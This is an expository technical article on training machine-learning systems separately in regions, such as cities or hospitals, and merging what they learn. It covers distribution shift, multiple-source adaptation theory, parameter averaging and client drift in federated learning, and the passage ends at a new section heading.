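# Training AI systems region by region and merging what they learn

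## What it means to train in separate regions and merge later

In region-by-region training, developers train a machine-learning system, or release it to the public, in separate small areas, then combine what it learned there into one system for all of them. A region is any bounded area or site with its own data, such as a city, a hospital, a country or a river basin. Developers work this way partly out of caution, since a fault in one city hurts fewer people than a fault in every city, and partly because they have little choice, since hospitals often aren't allowed to send patient records elsewhere. Because regions differ, what a system learns in one may be useless or wrong in another.

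An AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (such as a camera image or an X-ray) into an output (such as a steering command or a diagnosis). The model's behaviour depends on many internal numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. A local model is one trained on only one region's data. Merging means combining separately trained local models into one system, by any method.

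### From one city to the next

Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars in two cities. In one it hardly ever rains; in the other it rains most weeks.

The company first sets the places and conditions in which its automated vehicles are designed to drive, which vehicle engineers call an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016 and lists weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features as possible limits. ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development, gives the example of a motorway system whose domain is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. The company's first domain might be the dry city's central streets, at any hour, without rain.

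According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers must show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Even in the dry city, developers must therefore account for a rare thunderstorm.

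Next the company either trains a model on recordings from the dry city or sends in cars running a model it trained elsewhere. It tracks hard braking, staff interventions and collisions. If the record is good, it widens the domain, first to more streets, then perhaps to light drizzle, and each widening needs its own evidence. Meanwhile a second fleet has been learning in the rainy city. Eventually the company wants a single system that can drive in both cities, so it has to combine what the two fleets have learned.

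Then it moves on to a third city, where it snows. Some of what the cars meet there will be out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data from any earlier region. Experience sometimes carries over. The robotaxi company Waymo (2023) credited its rain testing in Miami with helping it run driverless service in wet weather in Phoenix and California. That case comes close to the example of the two invented cities, but it involved no merging, and the evidence is a company's account of its own engineering, with no comparison against a fleet that had skipped Miami.

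### Releasing one model in stages, or merging several

In a bounded release, a company trains one model centrally and deploys it in one region after another. There is only one set of weights, so nothing needs to be combined. With merging, each region trains its own model, and someone then has to combine those models into one system. A bounded release therefore provides no evidence about whether merging works, even if it runs for ten years without incident.

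Judging by Waymo's own description, its expansion is a bounded release. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes "one autonomous system that works across diverse conditions", the same in foggy San Francisco as in snowy Denver. In a new city, Waymo compares the driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, refines the software where needed and sends out the result in regular releases, according to its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). Experience from many cities goes into one driver, which resembles training on everybody's data together far more than averaging a Phoenix model with a Miami model. Both sources are promotional posts and neither explains the training in detail, so the classification rests on what the company says it is building.

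Phone keyboards are a familiar example of merging. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) named Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType keyboards as products that use federated learning, in which sites keep their data and repeatedly exchange and average model updates. Each site in these products is a single phone. The survey also covers federations of organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, each much closer in size to a region than a phone is. Its examples, in medicine, reinsurance and manufacturing, were mostly proposals at the time.

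A product can use both federated training and a staged release. Avent and colleagues describe how a model goes through an ordinary launch after federated training: manual checks, a live test with the new model on some devices and the old one on others, and then a staged rollout, so that engineers can catch bad behaviour and reverse it before it reaches many users. They add that this launch process is "usually independent of how the model is trained". Training and release are separate decisions, and evidence about one does not transfer to the other.

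### How regions differ

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Statisticians write x for the input and y for the right answer to classify these shifts. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between regions, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. Rain can cause this kind of shift. Waymo (2022) explains that wet roads create reflections in the camera images and droplets foul the sensors. The correct label for a pedestrian seen through droplets doesn't change. A single model for both cities is therefore possible in principle, because there is a single correct rule to learn.

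Under label shift, the proportions of the answers change, but each answer still goes with the same kinds of input. Suppose cyclists look alike in both cities but make up 10 per cent of road users in the dry one and 2 per cent in the rainy one. A model trained in the dry city will then predict "cyclist" too often in the rainy one. *Shift Happens* (2021) sets out a correction using Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the model's probability for each answer by that answer's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the dry-city model gives "cyclist" a probability of 50 per cent, the corrected figure for the rainy city is about 16 per cent. This requires no retraining, provided that the new proportions are known.

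Concept shift is the troublesome kind because P(y|x) differs between regions. If the dry city allows a right turn on a red light and the rainy city forbids it, the same picture of a red light and an empty junction has a different right answer in each city. No model that sees only the picture can be correct in both, however much data it gets. *Shift Happens* calls concept shift generally hard to adapt to, since the relation between input and answer has changed in an unknown way. Avent and colleagues conclude that some form of personalisation may be essential.

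The kind of shift depends on which inputs the model receives. A wet road has less friction, so a car must brake earlier. If the sensors detect the water, "brake earlier on wet asphalt" is one rule for both cities, and only the amount of wet asphalt differs, which is covariate shift. If the model receives only the car's speed and the distance to the car ahead, the same inputs require different braking in each city, which is concept shift. Adding an input, such as a wetness reading or the name of the city, can turn concept shift into covariate shift. Much of the local knowledge that seems to conflict may do so only because an input is missing, though a better rain sensor would not detect a difference in traffic law.

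Real regions mix these kinds, and the vocabulary is not settled. The same answer can also look different from place to place. Avent and colleagues mention parked cars, which snow covers in winter only in some parts of the United States, and *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) gives the example of two security cameras filming one object from different angles. Regions also change over time. In *Multiply Robust Estimation for Local Distribution Shifts with Multiple Domains*, Wilkins-Reeves, Chen and colleagues (2024) use influenza to separate change over time from differences between groups. Children and adults show different symptoms every year, while the share of each group that falls ill changes from season to season. Correcting for the seasonal change does not by itself correct for the difference in symptoms.

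### Five ways to combine what regions have learned

The methods differ most plainly in what has to leave the region.

| Method | What leaves the region | How often | What the cars run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Raw data | Whenever the company retrains | One model |
| Repeated averaging (federated learning) | Weights or updates to them | Every round of training | One model |
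| One-off parameter averaging | Weights of the finished model | Once | One model |
| Ensemble or routing | Whole models, or their predictions | Once, or at every input | All the local models |
| Combining statistical estimates | Summaries such as counts and rates | At each new estimate | Local models or settings, adjusted by the estimates |

Pooled training is ordinary machine learning on the combined data from all regions. It is the natural baseline for the other methods because the model trains on dry and wet streets together and can learn directly what distinguishes them.

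In repeated averaging, a server sends the current weights to the participating sites. Each site takes a number of small training steps on its own data and returns the result. The server averages the results, usually in proportion to each site's number of examples, and sends the average out again. Avent and colleagues put the typical number of rounds for training on phones at 500 to 10,000. Taking more local steps per round reduces the number of messages but gives the local models more time to diverge, which is known as client drift.

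One-off parameter averaging does the same arithmetic once, after local training has ended. With two cities, the merged weights are w = λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂, where the shares λ₁ and λ₂ are not negative and add up to one. The two models need the same structure, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and in practice they usually start from the same earlier model. In *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, for instance, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) work with 256 small add-on modules for one language model, each fitted to a different task. Without a shared starting model, the average may sit on a loss barrier, a stretch between the two models where error is higher than at either end.

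An ensemble averages the models' predictions and leaves their weights unchanged. If the dry-city model gives "cyclist" 80 per cent and the rainy-city model 40, an equal ensemble gives 60. Averaging the weights is a different operation, because a neural network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. An ensemble needs more computation, since every model must run on every input. Routing avoids this by choosing one model to answer, for example by sending wet frames to the rainy-city model and dry ones to the other. It needs a rule for choosing, however, and that rule can be wrong. Lotfi and colleagues use "routing" more broadly, for any average of weights in which each model's share changes with the input, with picking a single model as the extreme case. The method of Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues falls between ensembling and routing. They train base models on clusters of similar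 segments (countries grouped by continent, say), give each segment its own blend of those models and then refine the blend on the segment's own data.

Combining statistical estimates requires the least from each region. Each city might report only its rate of hard braking and the number of kilometres driven. Partial pooling then estimates each city's true rate as a weighted average of its own rate and the average of all cities, with more weight on the overall average where a city has driven little. These estimates can be used to set a speed limit or flag a bad district, but they cannot produce a driving model. *Cartel* (Daga, Nicholson and colleagues, 2019), a system for networks of small data centres, uses summary statistics to choose which sites share parts of their models. Sites send a shared service their error rates and the proportions of each class in their data. When errors jump at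 one site, the service looks for another with similar proportions and a model that is doing well, and the first site adopts parts of that model.

### The claimed benefits, and what could test them

Advocates of working region by region usually claim that harm stays within a small area. This benefit comes from bounded release, and merging can undo it, because a fault from the rainy city that enters the shared weights also reaches the dry city. Incident reports can show that a failure occurred and where, but calculating a failure rate also requires the distance driven, broken down by region and software version. Even with rates, comparing early cities with later ones provides weak evidence, because companies choose where to start and may well choose easy places. Splitting a fleet at random between old and new software is a better test of the software. To learn whether faults spread through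 merging, researchers can run controlled experiments in which they plant a fault in one region's data and look for it in the merged model.

Another claim is that data need not move. Hsieh, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020), in *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning*, give the usual reasons for wanting this: laws that restrict sending raw data across borders, the privacy of data on people's phones, and limited bandwidth. An auditor can check whether raw records stay where they are, but testing whether the weights reveal those records requires experiments in which someone tries to reconstruct them. Surveys of the obstacles that hospitals or firms report are useful for judging demand but provide little evidence about security.

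A local model may not fit local conditions better than a shared one. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues list three drawbacks of building a separate model for every segment: some segments have too few labelled examples, many segments require too much computation, and information that segments share is lost. Researchers can test whether local models fit better by training local, pooled and merged models and comparing them on fresh data from each region. To support a claim about new places, they have to withhold a whole region from training, because testing on a random sample of familiar streets will make the task look easier than it is in an unfamiliar city. Theory can identify the conditions that must hold for a combined model to come with a guarantee, but only data can show whether real regions meet them.

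The saving in communication is the easiest claim to measure, by counting how much data the sites transmit before the model reaches a given accuracy. Hsieh and colleagues designed a good test using 736,005 photographs of 41 kinds of mammal, sorted by where each was taken. They trained on them at five simulated sites, one per continent. The labels are very unevenly distributed. After adjustment for the number of pictures per continent, Oceania supplies 92 per cent of the kangaroos and Africa 72 per cent of the zebras. The researchers also divided the same photographs among the five sites at random. Since only the division of the pictures changes, they can trace a loss of accuracy to geography. They judged quality against training in which the sites exchange everything after every step. In their account, each site pulls the model towards its own data and frequent communication keeps it balanced,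 so savings in communication and quality of the model have to be measured together. The design reveals little about concept shift, however, because the correct label for an animal is the same on every continent.

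## Theory: when the predictions of local models can be combined

The company from the earlier example now has a dry-city model and a rainy-city model, and each makes few mistakes in its own city. The company wants one system for both cities but doesn't know what share of trips will come from each. Theorists call this problem multiple-source adaptation. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh first posed it in 2008 and broadened their results in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2009). *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) extended the theory to inputs with no single certain answer and gave a method for computing the solution.

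In the formal version there are p regions. Region k has a distribution Dₖ, which gives the probability of each input and answer there, and a local model hₖ. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, and each local model's average loss in its own region is at most some small number ε. The system will run on a target population that mixes the regions in unknown shares, with a share λ₁ of cases from region 1, a share λ₂ from region 2, and so on. The task is to combine the finished models so that the loss on the target stays small whatever the shares are. The theory covers only averages of the models' predictions, and averages of their weights behave differently.

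### Why a fixed average fails

Hoffman and colleagues use an example with two inputs to prove that the obvious solution, an ensemble that always weights every model equally, can fail. Region A contains only input a, whose right answer is 0, and region B contains only input b, whose right answer is 1. Each local model predicts its own region's answer for every input, so it has zero error in that region. The average of the two predictions is always 0.5, so the squared error (the square of the gap between prediction and answer) is 0.25 on both inputs.

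Other weights don't help. If A's model has weight α, the average predicts 1 − α everywhere, and the squared error on a half-and-half mixture is ((1 − α)² + α²)/2. This error is 0.34 at α = 0.8 and never less than 0.25. Pooled training would solve the problem, because a model trained on both inputs can learn to predict 0 for a and 1 for b.

The guarantee gets worse with more regions. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. Suppose each of p regions has its own input and its own answer, and each local model gives its home answer a probability of 1. A fixed average then gives the right answer in region k a probability equal to model k's weight. If the target could be any of the regions, equal weights are the safest choice, and the loss is log p, which is no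 better than guessing evenly among the p answers. The loss is 0.69 for two regions and 2.30 for ten.

These examples are deliberately extreme. Two real cities share most of their inputs, and where the local models agree, averaging their predictions does no harm. The proofs rule out a general guarantee for fixed averages without showing that fixed averages usually fail.

### Weighting each model by how common the input is in its region

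The remedy that Mansour and his co-authors proposed is to let the weights change with the input:

h(x) = w₁(x)h₁(x) + … + wₚ(x)hₚ(x), where wₖ(x) = zₖDₖ(x) / (z₁D₁(x) + … + zₚDₚ(x))

Here Dₖ(x) is how common input x is in region k, and the z's are fixed positive numbers that add up to one. By Bayes' theorem, wₖ(x) is the probability that x came from region k if each region's share of all inputs is its z. Suppose one kind of wet-road image makes up 1 in 1,000 frames in the dry city and 9 in 1,000 in the rainy one. With equal z's, the rainy-city model gets 90 per cent of the weight on such a frame.

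This distribution-weighted rule solves the two-input example. Input a never occurs in region B, so A's model gets all the weight at a and the combined prediction is 0. At input b the prediction is 1. Both predictions are correct, so the error is zero on every mixture.

The general guarantee needs the regions to share one labelling rule, meaning that P(y|x) is the same everywhere. Then, for any margin δ, however small, there is a choice of z's that keeps the loss at or below ε + δ on every mixture. (The proof adds a trace of the uniform distribution to each Dₖ, so that the weights are defined for every input.) It has three steps:

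1. If the target's shares happened to equal the z's, the denominators in the weights would cancel. The loss would then be at most the average of the local models' home losses, and so at most about ε. This step needs a convex loss, one for which the loss of an averaged prediction never exceeds the average of the losses.
2. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that for some choice of z's the combined system has almost the same loss in every region.
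3. The loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the regional losses. If those are almost equal, every mixture has almost the same loss as the one in the first step.

The company does not have to guess how many trips each city will supply, because one set of z's works for all shares. But Brouwer's theorem does not show how to find them, and neither did the original papers. Hoffman and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem that a standard iterative method can handle. The method may stop at a solution that is only locally best, but the objective is close to zero at the true solution, so engineers can check whether they have reached it.

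### What each region has to supply

The rule requires each region's local model and an estimate of how common any given input is in that region. This estimate is a pair of counts when there are only two possible inputs, but producing it for camera images is a hard statistical problem.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that rough estimates are enough, because they are used only to compare regions with one another. They tested this on three collections of digits, one of photographed house numbers (SVHN) and two of handwriting (MNIST and USPS). They trained a network on each collection, used the networks' internal features to estimate how common each input was in each collection, and chose the z's with 200 labelled images per collection. Averaged over the three test sets and their combinations, the distribution-weighted rule was right 94.7 per cent of the time, against 84.0 for an equal average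 of the predictions and 94.6 for one network trained on the pooled data. The test suits the theory well, because digits are labelled the same way in all three collections and every test set was a mixture of the training regions.

Errors in the estimates loosen the guarantee. If an estimate gives positive probability to inputs that never occur in its region, the bound becomes infinite and guarantees nothing. Hoffman and colleagues say that the estimators they used avoid this problem. But one of them, a Gaussian kernel estimate, gives every possible input some probability, so it avoids the problem only if every possible input can occur in the region, which would be hard to verify for driving footage.

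*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) describes a system that stores a summary of the style of each region's inputs instead of estimating the probability of single inputs. In a new place, it collects unlabelled inputs, compares their style with the stored summaries, and gives more weight to the classifiers from similar regions, without changing the classifiers. This relies on the assumption that places with similar styles need similar prediction rules, which would fail for two neighbouring cities with identical streets but different traffic laws.

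### When regions give opposite answers

Suppose instead that both regions see input a, but the answer is 0 in region A and 1 in region B. This is concept shift, as with the right turn on red. A predictor that ignores the region, even one trained on pooled data, must give the same number v in both. Its squared error is v² in A and (1 − v)² in B. Choosing v = 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 in both regions, and any other choice increases the error in one of them.

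The distribution-weighted rule does not solve this problem, because input a is equally common in both regions and the weights therefore reduce to the fixed numbers z. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, note that whenever the regions' distributions coincide, the rule becomes an ordinary ensemble with fixed weights.

For models that output probabilities, one theorem in the 2018 paper keeps the loss near ε on every mixture even if the regions disagree, but the combined scores need not add up to one. Hoffman and colleagues get this result by letting the weights depend on the answer as well as the input. In the example, answer 0 takes its score from A's model and answer 1 takes its score from B's, and both scores are 1. The log loss is zero whichever answer is right, but the scores add up to two. Rescaling them to add up to one makes each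 0.5, and the loss is log 2 again. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and for the rescaled rule with conflicting regions they give the same lower bound, log p, as for a fixed average. They suggest going back to weights that depend on the input alone, with an upper bound on the loss that grows as the regions' answers move apart and is infinite when the answers flatly contradict each other.

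Adding the region as an input removes the conflict, because each combination of input and region has one right answer. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues do this by fitting a separate blend of models for each segment. They assume that within each segment either P(y|x) or P(x|y) stays the same between training and use, but nothing about how segments relate to one another. However, this approach requires knowing which segment each case belongs to, and knowing the law in two cities doesn't tell you the law in a third.

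Mansour and colleagues allow each region its own labelling rule and add a penalty to their bound. The penalty equals the number of regions times the largest average gap between a region's rule and the target's, so milder disagreements add less. With five regions and a largest average gap of 0.02, the penalty is 0.10. Only inputs that occur in the target count towards the gap, so if two regions disagree about snow, this adds nothing to the penalty for a city where it never snows.

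Sometimes the input itself shows which region it came from. In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) built two contradictory regions out of number sequences. Each number is one higher than the last in one region and one lower in the other. They trained a local model on each region, then added a gate, a small network that sets how much weight each model's prediction gets for each sequence. The gated system had a lower loss than single models trained on an equal mix of both regions, whatever the test mixture. It also beat larger single models trained on the exact test mixture when each region supplied roughly 30 per cent or more of the cases, but lost to them when the mixture was more uneven. The gate reads the whole sequence, and two consecutive numbers are enough to tell which rule applies, whereas a picture of a red light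 at an empty junction doesn't show which region's rule applies.

Cortes and colleagues also prove an error bound for such gates in generative models, which assign a probability to every possible text or image. The bound holds for every mixture of the regions but varies considerably between mixtures. For two regions whose data do not overlap, each with a local error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 on an even mixture and 0.70 if all cases come from one region, which is what fixed equal weights achieve. They also argue that a gate can beat pooled training, because a pooled model's average error over the separate regions cannot fall below a measure of how different the regions are. But the identity behind this argument holds for any model, including the gated one. The argument compares the gate's error on the mixture with the pooled model's average error on the separate regions, which is a different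 quantity. The case for the gate over pooled training therefore rests more on the experiments than on the theorem.

### Targets outside the mixture

A third city will rarely be an exact mixture of the first two. Mansour and colleagues therefore extended the guarantee to any target distribution P. They measure how far P lies from the closest mixture Q with the Rényi divergence, which they convert into a factor d:

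d = (Σ P(x)^α / Q(x)^(α−1))^(1/(α−1))

The number α, which must be greater than 1, sets how heavily large ratios between P and Q count. At α = 2, d is the average of P(x)/Q(x) over the target's inputs, that is, how many times more common an input is in the new city than in the mixture. If the two distributions are the same, d = 1. Leaving out the small margin δ, the bound for the distribution-weighted rule is

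loss ≤ (d × ε)^((α−1)/α) × M^(1/α)

where M is the largest possible loss. With a home error of 0.01, a divergence factor of 4, α = 2 and M = 1, the bound is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2. That is twenty times the home error. If 4 is the maximum ratio as well as the average, α can grow without limit and the bound falls to 0.04. What hurts most is a small set of inputs that are rare at home and common in the new place.

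The bound is close to the best possible. For any yes-or-no classifier, Mansour and colleagues construct a target in which only the inputs it gets wrong are more common. With the numbers above, those inputs become about 17 times as common and the error rises to 0.17. A real city is unlikely to be this unfavourable, but this theory cannot rule it out, and only tests in new regions can show how high the error usually gets.

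The distribution-weighted rule can work well even when the target is not a mixture of the regions. Mansour and colleagues simulated four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. One region contained three of the clusters, and the other contained a different three. The target gave all four clusters equal shares, which no mixture of the two regions can do. Each local model misclassified the quadrant missing from its training data, but the distribution-weighted rule handled the target well because every quadrant had data from at least one region.

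The bound gives no information about inputs for which no region has data. Suppose it snows in the third city but not in the first two. For a snowy image x, Q(x) is zero and P(x) is not, so d is infinite, even if only one frame in a million shows snow. The local models might still handle snow well, but the theory can't distinguish that case from one where they fail badly. The smoothed rule in the proof gives the models equal weights on such inputs, so there it reduces to the fixed average. An engineer can still get a finite bound by assuming the maximum loss of 1 on those inputs. If 5 per cent of frames show snow and the bound on the rest is 0.2, the overall loss is at most 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.24.

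### The best joint error, and the effect of pooling

A different bound applies when a single model is carried from a source region to a target region. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) proves that the model's error in the target is at most the sum of three terms. The first is its error in the source. The second is a distance between the two regions' inputs, based on how much the rate at which two models of the same type disagree can differ between the regions. The third is the best joint error, which is the smallest total of source and target error that any one model of that type can reach.

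In each version of the example, one of the last two terms is zero and the other is large. When region A sees only a and region B only b, one rule fits both regions, so the joint error is zero, but the distance is at its maximum. When both see only a and give opposite answers, the distance is zero and the joint error is 1, because any yes-or-no rule is right in one region and wrong in the other. Unlabelled data from a new city can reveal the first problem but not the second, so a company that checks only whether the new streets look familiar may miss a conflict between the regions' answers.

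Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, analyse each input separately instead of using the single distance. They study a classifier trained on a weighted pool of target and source data and scored only on the target. At each input, a region's "vote" is how common the input is there, multiplied by the difference between the probability of yes and the probability of no. The pooled vote is the weighted average of the regions' votes. If the target's vote is 0.2, the source's is −0.3, and the source's share of the total weight is u, the pooled vote is 0.2 − 0.5u. The pool therefore favours yes, the target's answer, when u is below 0.4, and no when u is above 0.4.

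A region with the smaller share of the weight can still determine the combined answer. Suppose the source has a third of the weight and is just as confident as the target, but the disputed input is three times as common in the source as in the target. The source's vote then outweighs the target's by 1.5 to 1. Cutting the source's share below a quarter would restore the target's answer, but it would also reduce the source's help on every input where the two agree. Even before the answer flips, training does little to prevent mistakes where the votes nearly cancel, because a mistake that is serious in the target adds almost nothing to the error on the pool. For any pair of regions and any weight, Chen and Feng compute exactly how much target error is compatible with a given error on the pool. Their calculation is for hinge loss, the loss that support vector machines use.

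More source data solves only part of this. For one family of problems, in which the source's dividing line between yes and no is tilted relative to the target's, Chen and Feng show that m source examples are worth about s²/(1/m + τ²) target examples, where s is the strength of the shared signal and τ is the size of the tilt. With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, 100 source examples are worth 50 target examples and 10,000 are worth 99. Adding more source examples can never raise this above 100, because even perfect knowledge of the source leaves the tilt unknown.

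Several regions together can be more useful than any of them alone. *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer* (2026) therefore counts a region as transferable if it can make up a substantial part of some mixture whose coefficients are close to the target's. For example, if the target's coefficient is 5, regions with coefficients of 3 and 7 are each off by 2, but an equal mixture of them gives 5. The theory needs an extra condition to exclude regions whose errors cancel only by accident.

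Non-negative weights cannot correct for a region whose labels are systematically reversed. Chen and Feng analyse a class of problems in which the source's labels are the opposite of the target's. Flipping every source label gives an accurate classifier. If the labels are not flipped and the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample, the support vector machines they study have an exponentially larger worst-case error than the best method. This holds for any non-negative weights, even when the reversal is known.

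## Theory: what happens when the parameters of local models are averaged

Averaging the weights of local models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them, whereas combining their predictions requires running them all. How well the averaged model performs depends on how the loss changes between one region's weights and another's.

### A single average when the data are alike

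The easiest case is a loss that is convex in the weights. Plotted against the weights, such a loss looks like a bowl, and the average of two sets of weights never has a higher loss than the two have on average. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, split a dataset at random among m machines, with n examples each. Each machine finds the weights that fit its own share best, and a server averages the m results once. The expected squared distance between this average and the best weights for the whole population is then at most about

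A/(nm) + B/n²

where A and B depend on the problem but not on n or m. Pooled training on all nm examples would also have an error of order 1/(nm). The extra term comes from bias. Some of each machine's error is the luck of the draw, and those errors tend to cancel in the average. But the estimates may also lean the same way on every machine, and averaging cannot remove a shared lean.

The bias hardly matters as long as there are fewer machines than examples per machine. With 10 machines and 10,000 examples on each, 1/(nm) is 0.00001 and 1/n² is a thousand times smaller. With 10,000 machines and 100 examples on each, 1/n² is a hundred times larger than 1/(nm), so the bias dominates.

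The result requires all examples to come from the same distribution and the best weights to lie inside the permitted range. The loss must also curve enough at the best weights to rise measurably as the weights move away, and this curvature must change smoothly. Zhang and colleagues show why smoothness matters with a one-weight problem whose best value is zero and whose loss curves twice as sharply below zero as above it. Chance errors move the estimates further up than down, so the estimates are too high on average by about 1/√n, and the squared error stays at order 1/n however many machines take part. They consider this example pathological and say that ordinary linear and logistic regression usually meet the conditions. They also propose a correction in which each machine refits the model on a random part of its own data, estimates its bias from the change and subtracts it. This reduces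 the extra term to order 1/n³.

*Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization using an Approximate Newton-type Method* (Shamir, Srebro and Zhang, 2013) argues that the curvature condition is a stronger assumption than it appears, because curvature often comes from a penalty on large weights, and engineers usually make that penalty smaller as the data grow. For m machines with n examples each, and curvature λ below 1/(9√n) (about 0.001 when n is 10,000), the paper constructs a one-weight problem in which averaging gives no improvement over a single machine. The averaged model has an error of order 1/(λ²n) however many machines are used, while pooled training has an error of order 1/(λ²nm), which is roughly a hundred times smaller with 100 machines. The bias correction does not help here either. Because this is a worst case, it shows that the guarantee needs the curvature condition, but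 not how often averaging fails in practice.

### When each region has different best weights

Data differs systematically between regions, unlike random shares of one dataset. Suppose the dry-city and rainy-city models each have a single weight w, with a loss of 9w² in the dry city and (w − 10)² in the rainy one. The local optima are 0 and 10. Their plain average is 5, where the losses are 225 and 25, a total of 250. The joint optimum is w = 1, where the losses are 9 and 81, a total of 90. Averaging is much worse here than using the dry city's model in both places, which would give a total of 100. More data would not help, because both local optima are already exact.

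The plain average fails because the dry city's loss rises nine times as fast as the rainy city's. The curvatures (the second derivatives of the losses) are 18 and 2. Weighting each local optimum by its curvature gives

w = (18 × 0 + 2 × 10) / (18 + 2) = 1

which is exactly the joint optimum. The rule is exact for any losses of this quadratic form. With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix that also records how the weights affect one another.

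Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, apply this idea to neural networks. They treat each trained model as the centre of a bell curve of plausible weights and look for the weights that are most probable under all the curves together. If every curve is equally wide in every direction, the answer is the plain average. Fisher merging sets the widths from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions react to a small change in a weight and which approximates the curvature at a trained optimum. For each weight j, the merged value is

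wⱼ = Σ λₖFₖⱼwₖⱼ / Σ λₖFₖⱼ

where the sums run over the regions k, F is the Fisher information and λₖ is an overall importance that the engineer gives to region k. With equal λ's and Fisher values in the ratio 18 to 2, this again gives 1.

Fisher-weighted averaging is only approximate for a real network. The full Fisher matrix of a model with a million weights has a trillion entries, so Matena and Raffel keep only the diagonal, which ignores how weights interact. They estimate the Fisher information as an average per example, so a region with ten times as much data has no more influence on the merged model unless the engineer raises its λ. Curvature at one optimum may be a poor guide to the loss far away, so they merge only models that started training from the same weights.

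Even a perfect merge leaves the rainy city with a loss of 81. *Model Aggregation via Good-Enough Model Spaces* (Guha and Smith, 2018) proposes an alternative that detects such conflicts. Each site sends its best weights and a radius within which models are still accurate enough for that site, and the server looks for a point inside every radius. If the dry city's loss may be as high as 36, w can be anywhere from −2 to 2. If the rainy city's may be as high as 81, w can be anywhere from 1 to 19, so any value between 1 and 2 suits both. If the rainy city's limit is 49 instead, its range starts at 3 and no value of w suits both. The engineers then know before deployment that they must relax a standard or keep two models.

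### Client drift in repeated averaging

Repeated averaging during training lets the regional models correct one another, but client drift grows with the number of steps each region takes between averages.

Both cities start at the joint optimum, w = 1. Each training step subtracts the slope of the local loss, multiplied by a step size of 0.05, from the weight. The slope is 18 in the dry city and −18 in the rainy one, so the first step moves their weights to 0.1 and 1.9, which still average to 1. If each city takes a second step before averaging, the result changes. The dry city has almost reached its own optimum and its slope has shrunk to 1.8, while the rainy city's slope is still −16.2. Their weights become 0.01 and 2.71, and the average moves away from the joint optimum to 1.36, even though both cities computed their steps correctly.

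Over many rounds, the weight settles where these movements balance:

| Local steps per round | Final weight | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 94 |
| 10 | 3.94 | 177 |
| Unlimited | 5.00 | 250 |

With unlimited steps, each city reaches its own optimum in every round, and repeated averaging is no better than a single average.

Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, derived the general condition that the final weights must satisfy. When sites take more than one local step before averaging, this condition differs from the one for the joint optimum, even if every site uses all its data at every step. The two conditions agree when all sites have the same best weights, but Pathak and Wainwright note that there would then be little point in sharing. They also found that FedProx, a variant that penalises each site for moving far from the shared weights, generally fails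 to settle at the joint optimum. Their own method, FedSplit, has the joint optimum as its fixed point for convex problems.

Smaller steps reduce the drift but slow training. With ten local steps of size 0.005, the example settles at 1.35 instead of 3.94, but each round closes only 35 per cent of the remaining gap instead of 83 per cent. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) argue in *SCAFFOLD* that federated averaging cannot avoid this slowdown in general. They construct convex problems on which its error after R rounds is at least proportional to G²/R², where G measures how much the regions' slopes differ. At that rate, reducing the error to a hundredth of its value takes ten times as many rounds.

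SCAFFOLD, the method they propose, corrects every local step. Each region k stores an estimate cₖ of its own slope, and the server stores c, the average of these estimates. The region then follows

corrected slope = local slope − cₖ + c

At w = 1 the dry city's estimate is 18, the rainy city's is −18, and c is 0. Both corrected slopes are zero, so w stays at 1 in both cities however many steps they take. In practice the estimates come from earlier rounds and are slightly out of date, but they improve as the weights settle. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the method converges however much the regions' data differ.

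This correction requires each region to send a second set of numbers as large as its model update and to store its estimate from one round to the next. This is easier for ten hospitals than for millions of phones, since a phone that takes part only once never uses its correction.

Adding regions also speeds up training, but only up to a point. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for strongly convex losses, the computation each region needs to reach a given accuracy falls in proportion to the number of regions, up to a maximum number that the paper derives. Beyond that number, the random sampling of examples at each training step leaves a small bias that more regions do not reduce. One-off averaging has the same weakness, because it also cancels independent errors but keeps shared ones.

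### Neural networks and the order of their hidden units

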